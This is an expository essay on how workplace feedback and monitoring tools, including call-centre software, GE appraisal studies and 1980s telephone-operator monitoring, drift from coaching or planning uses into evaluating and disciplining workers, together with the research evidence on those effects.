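# How feedback tools built for self-improvement become tools for evaluating workers

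## What feedback tools record and how the records come to be used for evaluation

Electronic performance monitoring is the use of technology to record, measure and report what individual workers do. For example, a call centre may record calls, a warehouse may log each scan of a parcel, and a bank may count its analysts' keystrokes. Employers use the records to train people, plan shifts, check safety and answer complaints, and also to decide who gets a bonus or a warning. Since the 1980s, workers and their unions have repeatedly complained that employers introduce such tools as teaching or planning aids and later use their output in disciplinary meetings.

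JRC's *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace*, a review of 398 articles for the European Commission, lists workers' thoughts, feelings and physiology among the things employers record, along with their movements and tasks. How an employer uses a record can matter more to the worker than what it contains. Developmental use means using a record to help the worker learn, with no effect on pay, ranking, discipline or job security. Evaluative use means using it to judge the worker for pay, ranking, promotion, discipline or dismissal. People Managing People's *Coaching and Surveillance Come in the Same Tool* describes a manager at the software company Cognite who learned from an analysis of his own hiring interviews that 90 per cent of his questions had been closed-ended. This use was developmental, but it would have been evaluative if the same figure had appeared in his annual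 review.

Many tools are introduced for operational purposes, such as locating parcels or forecasting busy hours, rather than for self-improvement or evaluation. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, sort monitoring into four groups by purpose: appraisal and loss prevention; development; administration and safety; and monitoring for which the employer gives no reason. They define purpose as the rationale that the employer communicates. Under this definition, a system can move from one group to another when the employer's stated rationale changes, even if the equipment stays the same.

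Drift occurs when a tool or its records, which had a stated developmental or operational use, come to be used for evaluation. The more common name is function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data system properly does. The change is hard to notice because each step tends to look like a small extension of the one before. Data-protection law has a rule against function creep called purpose limitation, which forbids organisations from using data collected for one stated purpose for an incompatible one.

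### The path of one recorded call

Amazon Connect, the call-centre software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a convenient example because AWS publishes its manuals. AWS openly sells it for both coaching and evaluation, so an employer that buys it for both is not repurposing a coaching tool.

Amazon Connect Contact Lens records customer conversations and can also record workers' screens. AWS's *Set up and review agent screen recordings in Amazon Connect Contact Lens* illustrates screen recording with an imaginary worker, Jane Doe, who takes four minutes to handle a refund when most of her colleagues take two. Her manager can watch the recording to find out why. The aim is coaching, but the example starts by comparing a named worker with her peers, which is a large part of an appraisal. A manager can also return to the recording after a complaint.

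Software then turns the speech into text. According to AWS's *Connect Customer Contact Lens*, it analyses the text for customer sentiment, recurring themes and compliance risks, and it can remove sensitive customer details. Because searching text takes seconds, while listening to a call takes about as long as the call did, transcription lets a manager look for a fault across months of work without knowing beforehand which call contains it.

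Quality monitoring means listening to or reading a worker's customer contacts and marking them against a list of criteria. In the manual version, described in AWS's *Evaluate contact center agent performance in Amazon Connect*, a reviewer opens the audio or transcript, picks a form, answers its questions and submits it. Since December 2024, generative AI has been able to fill in and submit the form for any or all of a worker's calls (AWS, *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now automates agent performance evaluations using generative AI*, 2024). Both versions turn conversations into scores, which an employer can average, compare and measure against a pass mark.

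Workers see the results of their evaluations, and managers can have the system email those who score poorly. AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens can now automatically email agents* (2025) gives the example of scores below 50 per cent. The worker can then confirm having read the evaluation and add a note. In the sample note in AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now enables you to capture agent acknowledgements* (2025), the worker accepts feedback about showing more empathy towards angry customers. A coach can take this acknowledgement as a sign that the advice got through, while someone preparing a disciplinary case can use it as evidence that the worker knew the standard and accepted the criticism.

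Supervisors also see a dashboard that shows scores beside the number of contacts handled and the average handling time, and compares individuals with similar groups, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now provides a dashboard with aggregated insights* (2025). Genesys' *Agent evaluations* describes a similar screen in a rival product, with each worker's number of evaluations and average score. AWS presents its dashboard as a way to find strengths and room for improvement and doesn't mention layoffs or bonuses, but anyone could use those averages to rank workers.

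The record is then stored, and managers can search for contacts as far back as two years. A worker's bad spring stays on file even if they later improved, and a manager who decides in November to dismiss someone can look for reasons in January's calls. Tung, Sonn and colleagues (2025) warn in *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* that software flags infractions a human manager would probably have missed, and that it can add up minor ones as grounds for discipline. They wrote the paper for the National Employment Law Project, an American group that campaigns for workers.

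The last step is export. An administrator chooses a storage location, and the employer can stream evaluation results to it from the call software. Engineers can then join the results to personnel records of pay, absences and warnings, and a score can automatically feed a bonus formula or a redundancy list. A promise that scores are for coaching is easiest to overlook at this stage, because the people who run payroll may never have heard it. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers to organise, told the Associated Press that employers can now build "dossiers" for punishing workers or predicting their behaviour (Bussewitz, 2026, *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*).

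### Routes to evaluative use

Feedback records can come to be used for evaluation even if the employer never planned to deceive anyone, often because the data already exist and cost nothing more to use. Supervisors once had to collect evidence themselves, but electronic systems gather it continuously, "with little concern for its ultimate purpose", as Ravid and colleagues put it. Checking calls has also become cheap. Frontdoor, a customer that AWS quotes, now checks fifty times as many calls without raising its costs. Old records also accumulate by default. David Rice observes in his People Managing People article that the retention period is often whatever the vendor set, and that by the time anyone asks about it, the company has 14 months of transcripts.

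Managers also have targets. Employers can check whether each manager has completed, say, five evaluations per worker per month, and can compare how strictly managers mark, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect now provides metrics on completion of agent performance evaluations* (2025). A team leader who is responsible for average handling time will want to know which workers are raising it, and can find out from the coaching file. Bussewitz describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients.

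When a company has to decide on layoffs or bonuses, it suddenly needs to rank its workers. A company that must cut one post in ten by the end of the month, for example, needs a list, preferably one it can defend to a tribunal. If the coaching scores are the only figures that cover everyone on the same scale, somebody will propose using them, whatever the company said when it introduced the scores.

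When a record reveals a safety problem, the employer may have to act on it. A coach who hears a nurse give a caller the wrong dose cannot treat the call only as a lesson. An employer that knows of dangerous conduct and does nothing may be liable for the resulting harm, so a careful employer cannot honestly promise that no record will ever have consequences. Ballot Jones's *The Slippery Slope to Function Creep* argues that people readily accept tools sold for safety as responsible, although employers can repurpose the data relatively easily. One of its examples is Readi, fatigue-prediction software from the Canadian company Fatigue Science, which can show an employer whether risk is "concentrated among a few workers". An employer that learns this has good reason to take those workers off a shift, and they may lose pay as a result.

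Finally, the people who made the promise leave. When one company buys another, it acquires the servers and files, but its managers may not know what a former head of operations told the staff at a meeting. As Rice writes of new managers, "Policies are revised by people who did not write them." Rice is a columnist and documents no case of this, but his argument requires only ordinary staff turnover.

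### Why the promise is hard to believe

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a worker could show a mistake to a coach. The advice is worth 10 to her, but she loses 50 if the mistake reaches her appraisal. If the chance of that is *p*, showing the mistake is worth 10 − 50*p* on average, which is positive only when *p* is below 20 per cent. She gains 5 on average if *p* is 10 per cent but loses 5 if it is 30 per cent, in which case she does better to keep quiet.

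The threshold is the gain divided by the loss, so it falls as the loss grows. If she could lose her job over the mistake, and she puts that loss at 200, she should disclose the mistake only if the chance of reuse is below 5 per cent. The risk also grows the longer the employer keeps the record. Suppose the chance of reuse is 10 per cent each year. With the earlier, smaller loss, disclosure is barely worthwhile if the record is kept for two years, when the total chance is 19 per cent, and not worthwhile if it is kept for three, when the chance is 27 per cent.

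An employer cannot lower *p* much by making promises, because an insincere employer can make the same promise as easily as a sincere one. A broken promise is also hard for the worker to detect, since a supervisor who has read her coaching score can mark her down without citing it. Workers also have reason to doubt stated purposes in general. *Surveillance Creep* (Farthing, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) reports Australian polling in which 65 per cent of workers found monitoring acceptable for training, but only 44 per cent for tracking productivity. An employer that wants to avoid objections to a new tool therefore has a reason to call it a training tool. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Management at Work* (Molnar, 2025), a review for Ontario's privacy commissioner, acknowledges that monitoring can serve training and safety, but concludes that a disproportionate amount of it aims to control workers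 and raise productivity.

Changing who can open the record and how long it is kept would change *p*. Rice proposes asking who sees the output, whether the worker can act on it, and whether the record is kept after it is no longer needed. Only the second question concerns the quality of the coaching, while the others concern access and deletion, which a worker can sometimes check.

When software records every call, workers cannot choose whether to disclose their calls. They can still withhold other information, such as that they need help, that they did not understand the new refund rules, or what they really think when they fill in the evaluation form. A coach needs this information at least as much as the score.

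### The employer's case

Employers have a serious argument for evaluating workers and for using good records to do it. The usual alternative is a supervisor's impression, based on a handful of calls and influenced by how well the supervisor and worker get on. A fuller record, marked on one set of criteria, can be more consistent, and it gives the worker something specific to dispute, which an impression does not. For example, workers on Amazon Connect can contest a low mark for active listening by pointing to the moments when they did listen, and a designated manager must resolve the appeal, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect launches an appeals workflow for agent performance evaluations* (2026). But consistent marks can still be inaccurate, because a form that omits whether the customer's problem was solved will be wrong in the same way for everyone.

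*The Invisible Eye*, which reports two field studies, found that call quality was higher when there was less time between assessments. This association doesn't show how much of any benefit came from feedback and how much from workers knowing they were being assessed.

Evaluation also matters to customers and colleagues. A customer who gets bad advice about a loan wants the company to find out, and so do the colleagues who take the angry calls afterwards. CIPD, the British professional body for personnel managers, says that monitoring can protect staff in hazardous jobs as well as property and stock, but that employers must tell staff about the monitoring and the reasons for it. These arguments therefore support evaluating workers openly, and an employer who wants to use records for appraisal can say so on the first day.

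### What counts as a case of drift

A case counts as drift only if a source can establish that the tool was introduced for a stated developmental or operational purpose and was later used to evaluate workers. A contract, an arbitration ruling, a court judgment or an employer's own policy can establish both. A vendor's brochure can show that a use is possible, but not that an employer adopted it. Ballot Jones concedes that function creep is likely to be difficult to establish even for the safety tools that worry her. The test will miss cases because unannounced reuse leaves few records, and the cases it finds will come disproportionately from workplaces with unions, grievance files and lawyers.

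A tool that was evaluative from the start is not an example of drift, however harshly employers use it. Ballot Jones compares two sensor-equipped caps for construction workers that collect data in very similar settings. Wenco markets its SmartCap to prevent fatigue accidents, while WakeCap advertises "profit-impacting" data on what the workforce is doing. A builder who rates his crew with WakeCap data is using the product much as advertised. If he introduced SmartCap for safety and later used its data to rate his crew, that would be drift, provided that someone could document it.

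So far, JPMorgan Chase meets only the first condition. *JPMorgan has started monitoring the keystrokes, video calls, and meetings* (Burleigh, March 2026) describes a pilot that gives the bank's junior investment bankers a weekly report. The report compares the hours on their time sheets with an estimate based on their video calls, keystrokes and scheduled meetings. The bank said that the tool was about "awareness—not enforcement" and would not be used in evaluation. There is still a risk, because the records exist and the bank could change its policy. But the pilot does not count as drift until there is evidence that a manager has used one of the reports in a bonus or disciplinary decision.

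## Research on using the same feedback for coaching and for appraisal, 1965 to today

The best-known early study of the conflict between coaching and appraisal took place at General Electric. In a 1965 *Harvard Business Review* article, the psychologists Herbert Meyer, Emanuel Kay and John French reported on the company's appraisal interviews, in which managers told employees how well they had done. They advised employers to split the manager's two roles by holding one conversation to help an employee improve and another to explain her pay.

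Smith and Rutigliano write in their Gallup article *Scrap Your Performance Appraisal System* that the researchers chose a site where appraisals should have worked well. Managers there had intensive training in holding the interviews and judged people on their job responsibilities rather than their personal characteristics. They made slightly more positive comments than negative ones, but employees mostly took the praise as a way to soften the criticism. The praise tended to be general, while the criticism concerned particular incidents. Employees became defensive, and the more criticism they heard, the more their performance declined afterwards.

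Smith and Rutigliano conclude that pointing out weaknesses does not improve anyone's work, but their finding does not support so broad a conclusion. Managers may have criticised most the people whose work was already getting worse, and it might have kept getting worse without an interview. The evidence about pay is more useful here. The interviews took place around the time of salary decisions, and employees suspected managers of picking faults to justify a small rise. Someone who believes this has little reason to treat the criticism as advice, even if the advice is good.

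Some managers at General Electric replaced the annual appraisal with sessions to plan and review work. The short-term goals they set in these sessions were much more likely to improve performance. But the sessions differed from the annual appraisal in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of not discussing pay.

### Separate conversations, shared records

In 1979 General Electric commissioned a second, much larger study. *An Appraisal of Performance Appraisal* (Resnick and Mohrman, 1981) reported on more than 2,000 questionnaires from managers and their subordinates at nine sites. About half of the pairs answered questions both before and after an appraisal. By then, site procedures required managers to discuss pay and performance separately, much as Meyer and his colleagues had recommended.

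Subordinates did not particularly want this separation. Sixty-eight per cent of them thought managers should use appraisals "to a great extent" to communicate pay decisions, compared with 49 per cent of managers. Eighty-seven per cent of subordinates wanted at least some discussion of pay.

The procedures also separated the conversations more thoroughly than they separated the decisions. Only one of the nine sites directly tied appraisal to salary, but people at all nine linked the two indirectly, and people at two sites reported that appraisal ratings often changed salary plans. Interviews suggested that many employees underestimated how much their appraisals affected later pay and promotion decisions. Resnick and Mohrman urge caution about this finding because they held only a few interviews, though the questionnaires also indicated that many employees were unsure how the company used the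 information.

If the interviews were representative, keeping pay out of the conversation hid the evaluative use but did not end it. In the earlier illustration, a worker considers how likely a mistake is to reach her appraisal before deciding whether to show it to her coach. These employees probably underestimated that chance, so they would have spoken more freely than they should have. This helps the coach but can cost the employee money.

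Resnick and Mohrman still recommended separate meetings for appraisal, pay and career planning, but they wanted managers to mention pay during the appraisal and explain afterwards how the appraisal had affected the salary decision. Their colleagues Bruce Prince and Ed Lawler, who were studying the effect of discussing salary, had tentatively concluded that the discussion made managers give more specific information and encouraged subordinates to take part. This counts against the simplest version of the 1965 advice. If managers don't mention pay, employees may wonder about it throughout the interview.

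The questionnaires also give a reason to be careful with employers' own reports that their coaching works. Seventy-six per cent of managers said the subordinate had obtained information that would help her make specific improvements, but only 40 per cent of subordinates agreed. Forty-six per cent of managers said performance had improved since the appraisal, compared with 7 per cent of subordinates. Neither group was neutral, but a company that asked only its managers would have received a more favorable account than its subordinates gave.

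### Giving the coach and the judge different jobs

An employer can go further and have different people do the coaching and the judging. Boswell and Boudreau (1998), in *Separating the Multiple Uses of Performance Appraisal*, studied an organisation that moved evaluation and discipline from immediate supervisors to the managers one level up. The immediate supervisor was then supposed to act as a coach or mentor, with little or no responsibility for evaluation. The researchers compared the affected employees with a control group whose arrangements stayed the same.

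Separating coaches from judges did not improve employees' attitudes, and employees in the separated group said they were less likely than the control group to use development tools in future. The study measured only intentions, so it does not show whether they later did less training. Still, it is one of the few studies in which the employer changed who judged employees, rather than what it told them about the purpose of the feedback.

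One possible explanation is that employees put more effort into development when the person who sees it can also recommend a pay rise. Another is that they doubted the supervisor would keep quiet, since the manager one level up presumably knew less about their daily work and would have had to ask somebody. If so, separating the roles would not have convinced them that the information was separate. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct, but the first would be a drawback of separating the roles even if the employer kept every promise.

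Developmental feedback does not always produce better work. In *Administrative and Developmental Functions in Performance Appraisals*, Stephan and Dorfman (1989) gave people either administrative or developmental feedback and measured their later performance. Administrative feedback improved accuracy but not speed, while developmental feedback improved speed but not accuracy. The people given developmental feedback also did better on a second task, which suggested to the researchers that their general motivation had risen. An employer that mainly needs accuracy, such as a pharmacy, could reasonably see this as a reason to use administrative feedback, although one experiment is limited evidence for a policy.

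### How purpose changes the marks

The purpose of an appraisal also affects the person giving the marks. A supervisor who knows that a low mark will cost someone a pay rise may give a higher one out of kindness or to avoid an argument, which psychologists call leniency.

Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, combined 22 experimental studies that compared ratings for administrative purposes, such as pay and promotion, with ratings for research or employee development. The administrative ratings were 0.32 standard deviations higher, after a correction for measurement error. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a worker who would get an average developmental rating would get an administrative rating higher than about 63 per cent of the developmental ratings.

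Three studies supplied 92 per cent of the total sample of 57,775, and one of them supplied 34,504. Jawahar and Williams gave every study equal weight so that the largest could not dominate the result. This was the cautious choice because it produced a smaller difference, 0.25 before the correction for measurement error, than the 0.40 that weighting by sample size would have given.

The effect was much larger in field studies (0.41) than in laboratory studies (0.09), and larger among raters from real organisations (0.50) than among students (0.22). A later laboratory study, the Virginia Tech thesis *Effects of purpose of appraisal on leniency errors* (1999), fits this pattern. In it, 109 undergraduates judged a teaching assistant on videotape, and the stated purpose made no detectable difference to their leniency. Students who will never meet the person they are rating have no awkward conversation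 to avoid, so laboratory experiments are likely to understate how much purpose matters when somebody's pay depends on the result.

Leniency is a problem for rankings when some supervisors are more generous than others, or when nearly everybody ends up near the top of the scale. If every supervisor raised every mark by the same amount, the order would stay the same. Jawahar and Williams cite an analysis in which job interviews predicted later ratings better when employers had collected the ratings for research (a correlation of 0.47) than for administration (0.36), which suggests the administrative ratings were less accurate. A similar analysis of mental tests found the opposite, but its administrative group contained only 581 people.

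These results help to explain why managers who need to rank people find coaching records attractive. The coach had less reason to flatter anyone, so the ratings may be franker than those in the official appraisal. But the advantage disappears once supervisors learn that coaching forms are being used this way, because they will then rate people knowing that the form may affect someone's pay. Jawahar and Williams considered collecting ratings for research and then using them for personnel decisions, and called this "a one-time solution at best" and at worst dishonest.

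Ratings can be inflated and still contain information. In *What Do Performance Appraisals Do?*, Cappelli and Conyon (2016) analysed appraisals at one American company between 2001 and 2007 and found that the scores were informative and affected important parts of the employment contract. However, the same employee's scores varied considerably over time. An employer that treats an old coaching score as a measure of someone's lasting ability may therefore be making a mistake, even if the score was accurate when it was given.

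### Feedback from colleagues and subordinates

Most of the appraisals above came from a boss. In 360-degree feedback, colleagues and subordinates also rate the employee, who is usually a manager. Employers generally introduced it for development, since a boss may never see how a manager treats her staff. Some later used the ratings in appraisals too.

Jawahar and Williams found that bosses rated their subordinates 0.40 of a standard deviation higher when the ratings were for administrative purposes, but subordinates rated their bosses only 0.09 higher. The smaller figure doesn't show that using subordinates' feedback for appraisal is harmless. Both figures come from a small number of studies, and they measure the gap between two sets of ratings, not how honest either set was. The gap would be small if subordinates were frank in both cases, but also if they flattered the boss in both because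 they were afraid of her.

Managers at General Electric wanted more feedback on their own performance than their subordinates were willing to give. Resnick and Mohrman suggested that the subordinates might have feared reprisals or felt defensive about giving it. These subordinates may care less about whether the form is labeled "development" than about whether their boss can work out who wrote what.

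Averaging ratings does not always hide who gave them. If a manager receives an average of 3 out of 5 from three subordinates, and two tell her they each gave her a 4, she knows the third gave her a 1. An employer can reduce this risk with an aggregation threshold, the smallest group for which a system will show results, but the threshold has to be high enough to prevent such deductions. The manager has a stronger motive to work out who gave each rating once the ratings affect her bonus.

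### Electronic monitoring and its stated purpose

With electronic monitoring, the record no longer depends on a supervisor's memory. *The Invisible Eye* also reports a second field study, which combined data from supervisors, employees and the monitoring system in two call centres. Where supervisors used the system more, employees did their tasks better and did more to help the organisation beyond their formal duties. The researchers found no significant link between supervisors' use of the system and counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working slowly.

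An employer can fairly cite these results in favour of regular monitoring, although supervisors who look at the system every week may also be more attentive in other ways. The studies do not show how an employer should use the records, because they compared how often supervisors monitored people, not whether the monitoring results affected pay.

In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined results from 70 independent samples. Monitoring was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly higher stress (0.11). It had no relationship with performance (−0.01), although performance is one of the main reasons employers give for monitoring. Counterproductive behaviour was slightly more common among monitored workers (0.09). These correlations are all small. A correlation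 of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in stress between people.

The averages combine laboratory studies, where the correlation between monitoring and stress was zero, with field studies, where it was 0.16. In one experiment that Siegel and colleagues discuss, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Being monitored during a task like that is probably less stressful than being monitored for years in a job one needs.

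In an analysis of 73 samples with 17,512 people, published in 2020, Ravid and his co-authors also found more stress among monitored workers, with a correlation of 0.19. Monitoring had a small positive relationship with task performance (0.11). The team's later, larger analysis found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, which agrees with Siegel and colleagues.

The 2020 analysis also compares monitored with unmonitored people separately for each purpose. The table gives the correlations Ravid and colleagues found, with the number of samples in brackets. An asterisk means the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

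| Purpose given to workers | Attitudes to work | Task performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal and loss prevention | −0.20* (9) | 0.08* (11) | 0.15* (10) |
| Development | 0.20 (3) | too few studies | no studies |
| Administration and safety | 0.05* (3) | 0.20* (10) | 0.16 (4) |
| No reason given | −0.27 (3) | −0.05 (8) | 0.19* (6) |

The row on development, which matters most for coaching tools, is nearly empty. The correlation with attitudes looks encouraging beside the −0.20 for appraisal, but it comes from three samples totaling 651 people. Its confidence interval runs from −0.26 to 0.61, so the true effect could be harmful or very helpful. Ravid and colleagues say that monitoring raises stress whatever its characteristics, but they acknowledge that people might find developmental monitoring significantly less stressful, and no study of it had measured stress.

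Siegel and colleagues also had too few studies of developmental monitoring to test their two predictions about it. Before collecting their data, they had predicted that monitoring would lower satisfaction less and raise stress less if it served the employee's interests and not just the organisation's. In the two samples that measured performance, the estimated correlation between developmental monitoring and performance was zero, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.17. They could compare monitoring for the organisation's benefit with monitoring that was not explained to workers, but the differences were too small and uncertain to interpret.

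Purpose may still matter, and individual studies give some reason to think it does. Siegel and colleagues cite call-centre research by Wells and others (2007) among the work suggesting that developmental, supportive monitoring can benefit workers. Tomczak and two co-authors (2017) advised employers to use monitoring for learning and development rather than deterrence. The advice is sensible, and most workers would presumably prefer that employers follow it, but research has not proved that developmental monitoring is harmless.

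### Feedback and targets

Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was more strongly associated with lower job satisfaction and higher stress when the system gave feedback, even though feedback lets workers see the results and learn from them. The correlation with job satisfaction was −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without it, and the correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback and −0.02 without it. The correlation with performance was 0.05 with feedback, too small to distinguish from zero.

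Siegel and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and workplaces that give automatic feedback may differ from others in ways that also cause stress. Call centres, for example, tend to have standardised work and a lot of monitoring. An older and more favourable analysis, Carroll (2006), looked at monitoring as a way of giving feedback and found that more of it went with better performance. The two findings are compatible if feedback makes people work harder but enjoy their jobs less, though the more recent figures offer little support for the idea that it makes them work harder.

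Targets also seem to matter. The correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 when workers had to reach a performance target and −0.08 when they did not, although the uncertainty around both figures is large. Targets can also work as intended. Siegel and colleagues cite a field experiment in which airline captains saved more fuel when they had a specific limit to meet. But in a coaching tool, a target resembles an appraisal even if it carries no bonus. A worker who sees that she is at 82 per cent of target is already being judged, and she may reasonably wonder who else can see the figure.

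Most of this research also describes an earlier kind of monitoring. Half of the studies in the analysis by Siegel and colleagues date from 2009 or before, and 40 took place in the United States. The final search for papers was in April 2022, more than two years before AWS's call-centre software could use generative AI to fill in an evaluation form for every call. A worker's bad afternoon can go unnoticed when a supervisor checks five calls a month, but not when software marks every call, so correlations from the older systems may not apply to the newer ones.

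### What workers hear and what employers do

Nearly all of this research defines purpose by what people hear or believe about it. When a study did not state the purpose clearly, Ravid and colleagues inferred it from what participants had heard. Siegel and colleagues classed monitoring as developmental when participants thought it benefited the employee. Neither method requires checking how the employer later used the records.

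Suppose two call centres introduce the same software and tell staff that it is only for coaching. One keeps its promise, and the other uses the scores the following year to choose whom to lay off. A survey in the first month would classify both as using developmental monitoring, and could find the same high satisfaction in both. Any good effects found in such a survey would come from workers believing the promise, so an employer who was lying could get them too.

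Short experiments have a related weakness. Researchers can vary what they tell participants about the purpose of the feedback, but participants leave after an hour and never find out whether they were told the truth, because no employer later makes decisions about them. These studies can measure the immediate effect of the explanation, but not what happens to trust after the first worker receives a warning based on a coaching score.

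A better trial would randomly assign teams within a company to one of two groups. Both would get the usual promise that scores are for coaching, but one would also get a technical block that keeps managers from opening the scores. The researchers would follow both groups through at least one round of bonuses or redundancies, recording how often workers asked for help and how well they performed. A difference between the groups would indicate that the block adds something to the promise. The trial would be slow, and few employers would welcome a study designed to detect whether they break their promise.

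Existing research offers some indirect support for giving workers protections they can check, such as the ability to switch off a recording, so that they don't have to trust their employer's stated purpose for it. In a separate comparison of forms of monitoring, Ravid and colleagues found that workers with more control over how and when they were monitored had better attitudes (a correlation of 0.24) and thought the monitoring fairer (0.26). Openness about how the monitoring worked was similarly correlated with better attitudes. More invasive monitoring, which covered more of workers' activity or gave them less control, was associated with worse performance (−0.22), though only six samples measured this.

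## Telephone operators and the first limits on electronic monitoring, 1980s and 1990s

Telephone companies monitored their operators long before most offices had computers. *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reported that supervisors had been listening in on calls for more than 80 years. By the 1980s the companies also had computers that timed every call. Unions and a few legislators responded with some of the earliest attempts to limit electronic monitoring.

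### Timing calls and listening to them

A directory assistance operator finds telephone numbers for callers. In the 1980s, a computer sent each call to an operator, who greeted the customer, typed in the name and pressed a key when the right entry appeared. A synthesised voice then read out the number while the computer sent her the next caller. The computer recorded how long she took to respond, find the entry and release the call, and combined these times into her average work time.

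An automatic call distributor, which sent each incoming call to a free employee, had to track which telephones were busy. It also recorded how long callers waited and how many hung up, which helped managers decide how many staff and lines they needed. Sorting the same records by employee produced an individual performance report. *Electronic Work Monitoring in Canada* describes such data as virtually a free by-product of automation.

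The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reproduces a sample report from the 1982 user's guide to one of these systems. In it, Susannah's five calls average 120 seconds, and Bill's four average 54. A manager could not tell from these figures whether Susannah was slow or had callers with harder questions.

In service observation, an early form of quality monitoring, a supervisor or specialist listened in on an operator's calls to check whether she was courteous, accurate and following company procedures. With older equipment, the operator might hear a click or a drop in volume when the supervisor joined the line, but most newer equipment was silent. One organisation made supervisors wear their headsets all day so that employees could not guess when they were listening.

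### From checking the service to judging the operator

A telephone company can measure how often customers get a wrong number by listening to a random sample of calls and counting the errors, without recording which operators made them. But a supervisor who wants to correct the errors needs the operators' names, and she can then use the same records in their appraisals. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, by 1987 telephone companies were using service observation to evaluate most of the country's 226,000 operators and service representatives.

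The Christian Science Monitor's *Workers squawk as bosses monitor their telephone `manners'* (1987) describes monitoring at a C&P Telephone office in Alexandria, Virginia. Supervisors listened to 30 of each operator's calls a month, or 60 if she was new. She did not know which calls they had chosen, but a supervisor coached her on the results the same day. A summary then went into her record. It did not affect her pay, which the union contract set, but courtesy and accuracy counted in her performance review, along with attendance and the number of calls she answered.

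The office manager, Nancy Almacy, gave an example of why the company wanted to listen to calls. A local business had complained of constant calls from strangers. C&P narrowed the cause down to one operator and monitored him intensively. When he felt he was falling behind, he tapped three easy keys instead of looking up the name, and the customer heard that business's number. C&P could not have found this by timing him, because the shortcut would have made his average work time look excellent. Pressure to be quick seems to have encouraged the shortcut. By then, C&P had reduced the weight of quantity in its reviews from a third to 20 per cent.

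The company still had a strong financial reason to care about speed. Its 600 operators took an average of 23 seconds to answer a call and give the number, and it valued each second cut from that average at $1.3 million because the operators could then answer more calls. One second is about 4 per cent of the time spent on each call, so if the operators were always busy, saving it would be like adding 26 operators.

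The same article reports that a directory assistance operator in Milwaukee was dismissed after she recognised a caller's voice and talked to him for 20 minutes while a supervisor listened. At C&P's average speed, she could have answered about 52 calls in that time. Ann Crump of the Communications Workers of America conceded that the operator should not have been chatting, but said the supervisor knew within seconds that the call was private and should have stopped listening. The case was still in a grievance procedure when the article appeared.

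Crump had some legal support, since courts had held that employers could listen to business calls but not personal ones. But a supervisor has to hear a few seconds of a call to know which kind it is, and those seconds may be enough to show that an operator is not working. If the supervisor had then hung up, the operator's conversation with her friend would have been protected, but she might still have lost her job. There is no evidence that her employer had promised to use service observation only for coaching or for checking the service, so her dismissal is not a documented case of drift.

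Arbitrators, who settle disputes under union contracts, were willing to accept evidence from monitoring. In *A Union Viewpoint* (1988), Karen Nussbaum, who led a union of office workers, describes a case at Western Union in which the arbitrator found monitoring a reasonable basis for disciplining someone over a personal call to a co-worker. She observes that arbitrators mostly asked whether the employer had followed the disciplinary procedure in the contract, and avoided the wider question of whether it should have used monitoring this way. Most contracts did not mention monitoring, so arbitrators had little else on which to base a decision. James Petrie, a management lawyer who spoke after Nussbaum at the same conference, cited a 1965 award that had already upheld the suspension of a Michigan Bell operator on evidence from telephone surveillance.

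### What employers did with the figures

The OTA estimated that employers evaluated 4 to 6 million American office workers partly or entirely on computer-generated figures. Much of its evidence came from Alan Westin, a professor at Columbia University, who studied 110 organisations between 1982 and 1984. Between 80 and 90 per cent of them kept individual statistics on at least some workers. About a quarter of these said they used the statistics only to assess groups, plan for busy periods and justify the cost of their office systems. The other three-quarters used them to make decisions about individuals. Those decisions included training as well as pay and promotion, so some of these employers may have used the figures only for training.

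A survey of 45 large New York firms found that only eight used automatically collected data to evaluate individuals, while six used it to appraise teams and 14 to plan staffing. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that nobody had reliable national figures. Some workers did not know that their employers were monitoring them.

Westin went back to the 110 organisations in 1985 and 1986 and found that the proportion using computer measurement to evaluate individuals had not risen. This suggests that data collected for planning do not always end up in appraisals, at least within two or three years. But the proportion could have stayed the same because some employers started evaluating individuals this way while others stopped. More than half of the organisations now reported a more formal system for setting standards and letting employees see their results.

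At a bank in the Midwest, a tool for checking computers came to be used for evaluating workers. The data processing department had installed a device that recorded the time, type, duration and user of every database enquiry and transaction, to check that the computers were responding as quickly as the department had promised. Managers in other departments received itemised reports and found that they could also use them to plan shifts, argue for more staff and time individual employees. By 1986 at least some departments were using the reports for what the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) called work monitoring, a term it applied only to statistics used in evaluating individuals. The OTA described this kind of monitoring as beginning "accidentally".

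Service observation could shift from training to discipline just as easily, because both used the same equipment. The Internal Revenue Service told the OTA that its supervisors listened fairly infrequently to staff who telephoned delinquent taxpayers, mainly to train new employees. However, the OTA also heard anecdotal accounts of a supervisor at one government agency who listened to certain workers almost constantly, to collect enough mistakes to discipline them.

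The OTA called the risk of such reuse "leakiness". It considered records of employees' telephone calls leaky because an employer that collected them to control costs could also use them to find out whom employees were talking to. It considered keystroke counts relatively "tight" because they were of little use outside job performance. This test does not cover the kind of reuse that happened at the bank, where the information never left the workplace. Planning figures that are useless to anyone else can still hurt an employee whose manager uses them in an appraisal.

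### Group figures in place of individual ones

Managers who only need to know how many operators to schedule can use the office's average work time. AT&T and the Communications Workers of America tested this in 1982 at an office in Tempe, Arizona, where 100 operators handled billing information for hotels. The office stopped measuring individuals and calculated average work time only for the group. It also ended secret remote listening and instead had a colleague sit beside the operator, listen to a few calls and discuss them with her afterwards.

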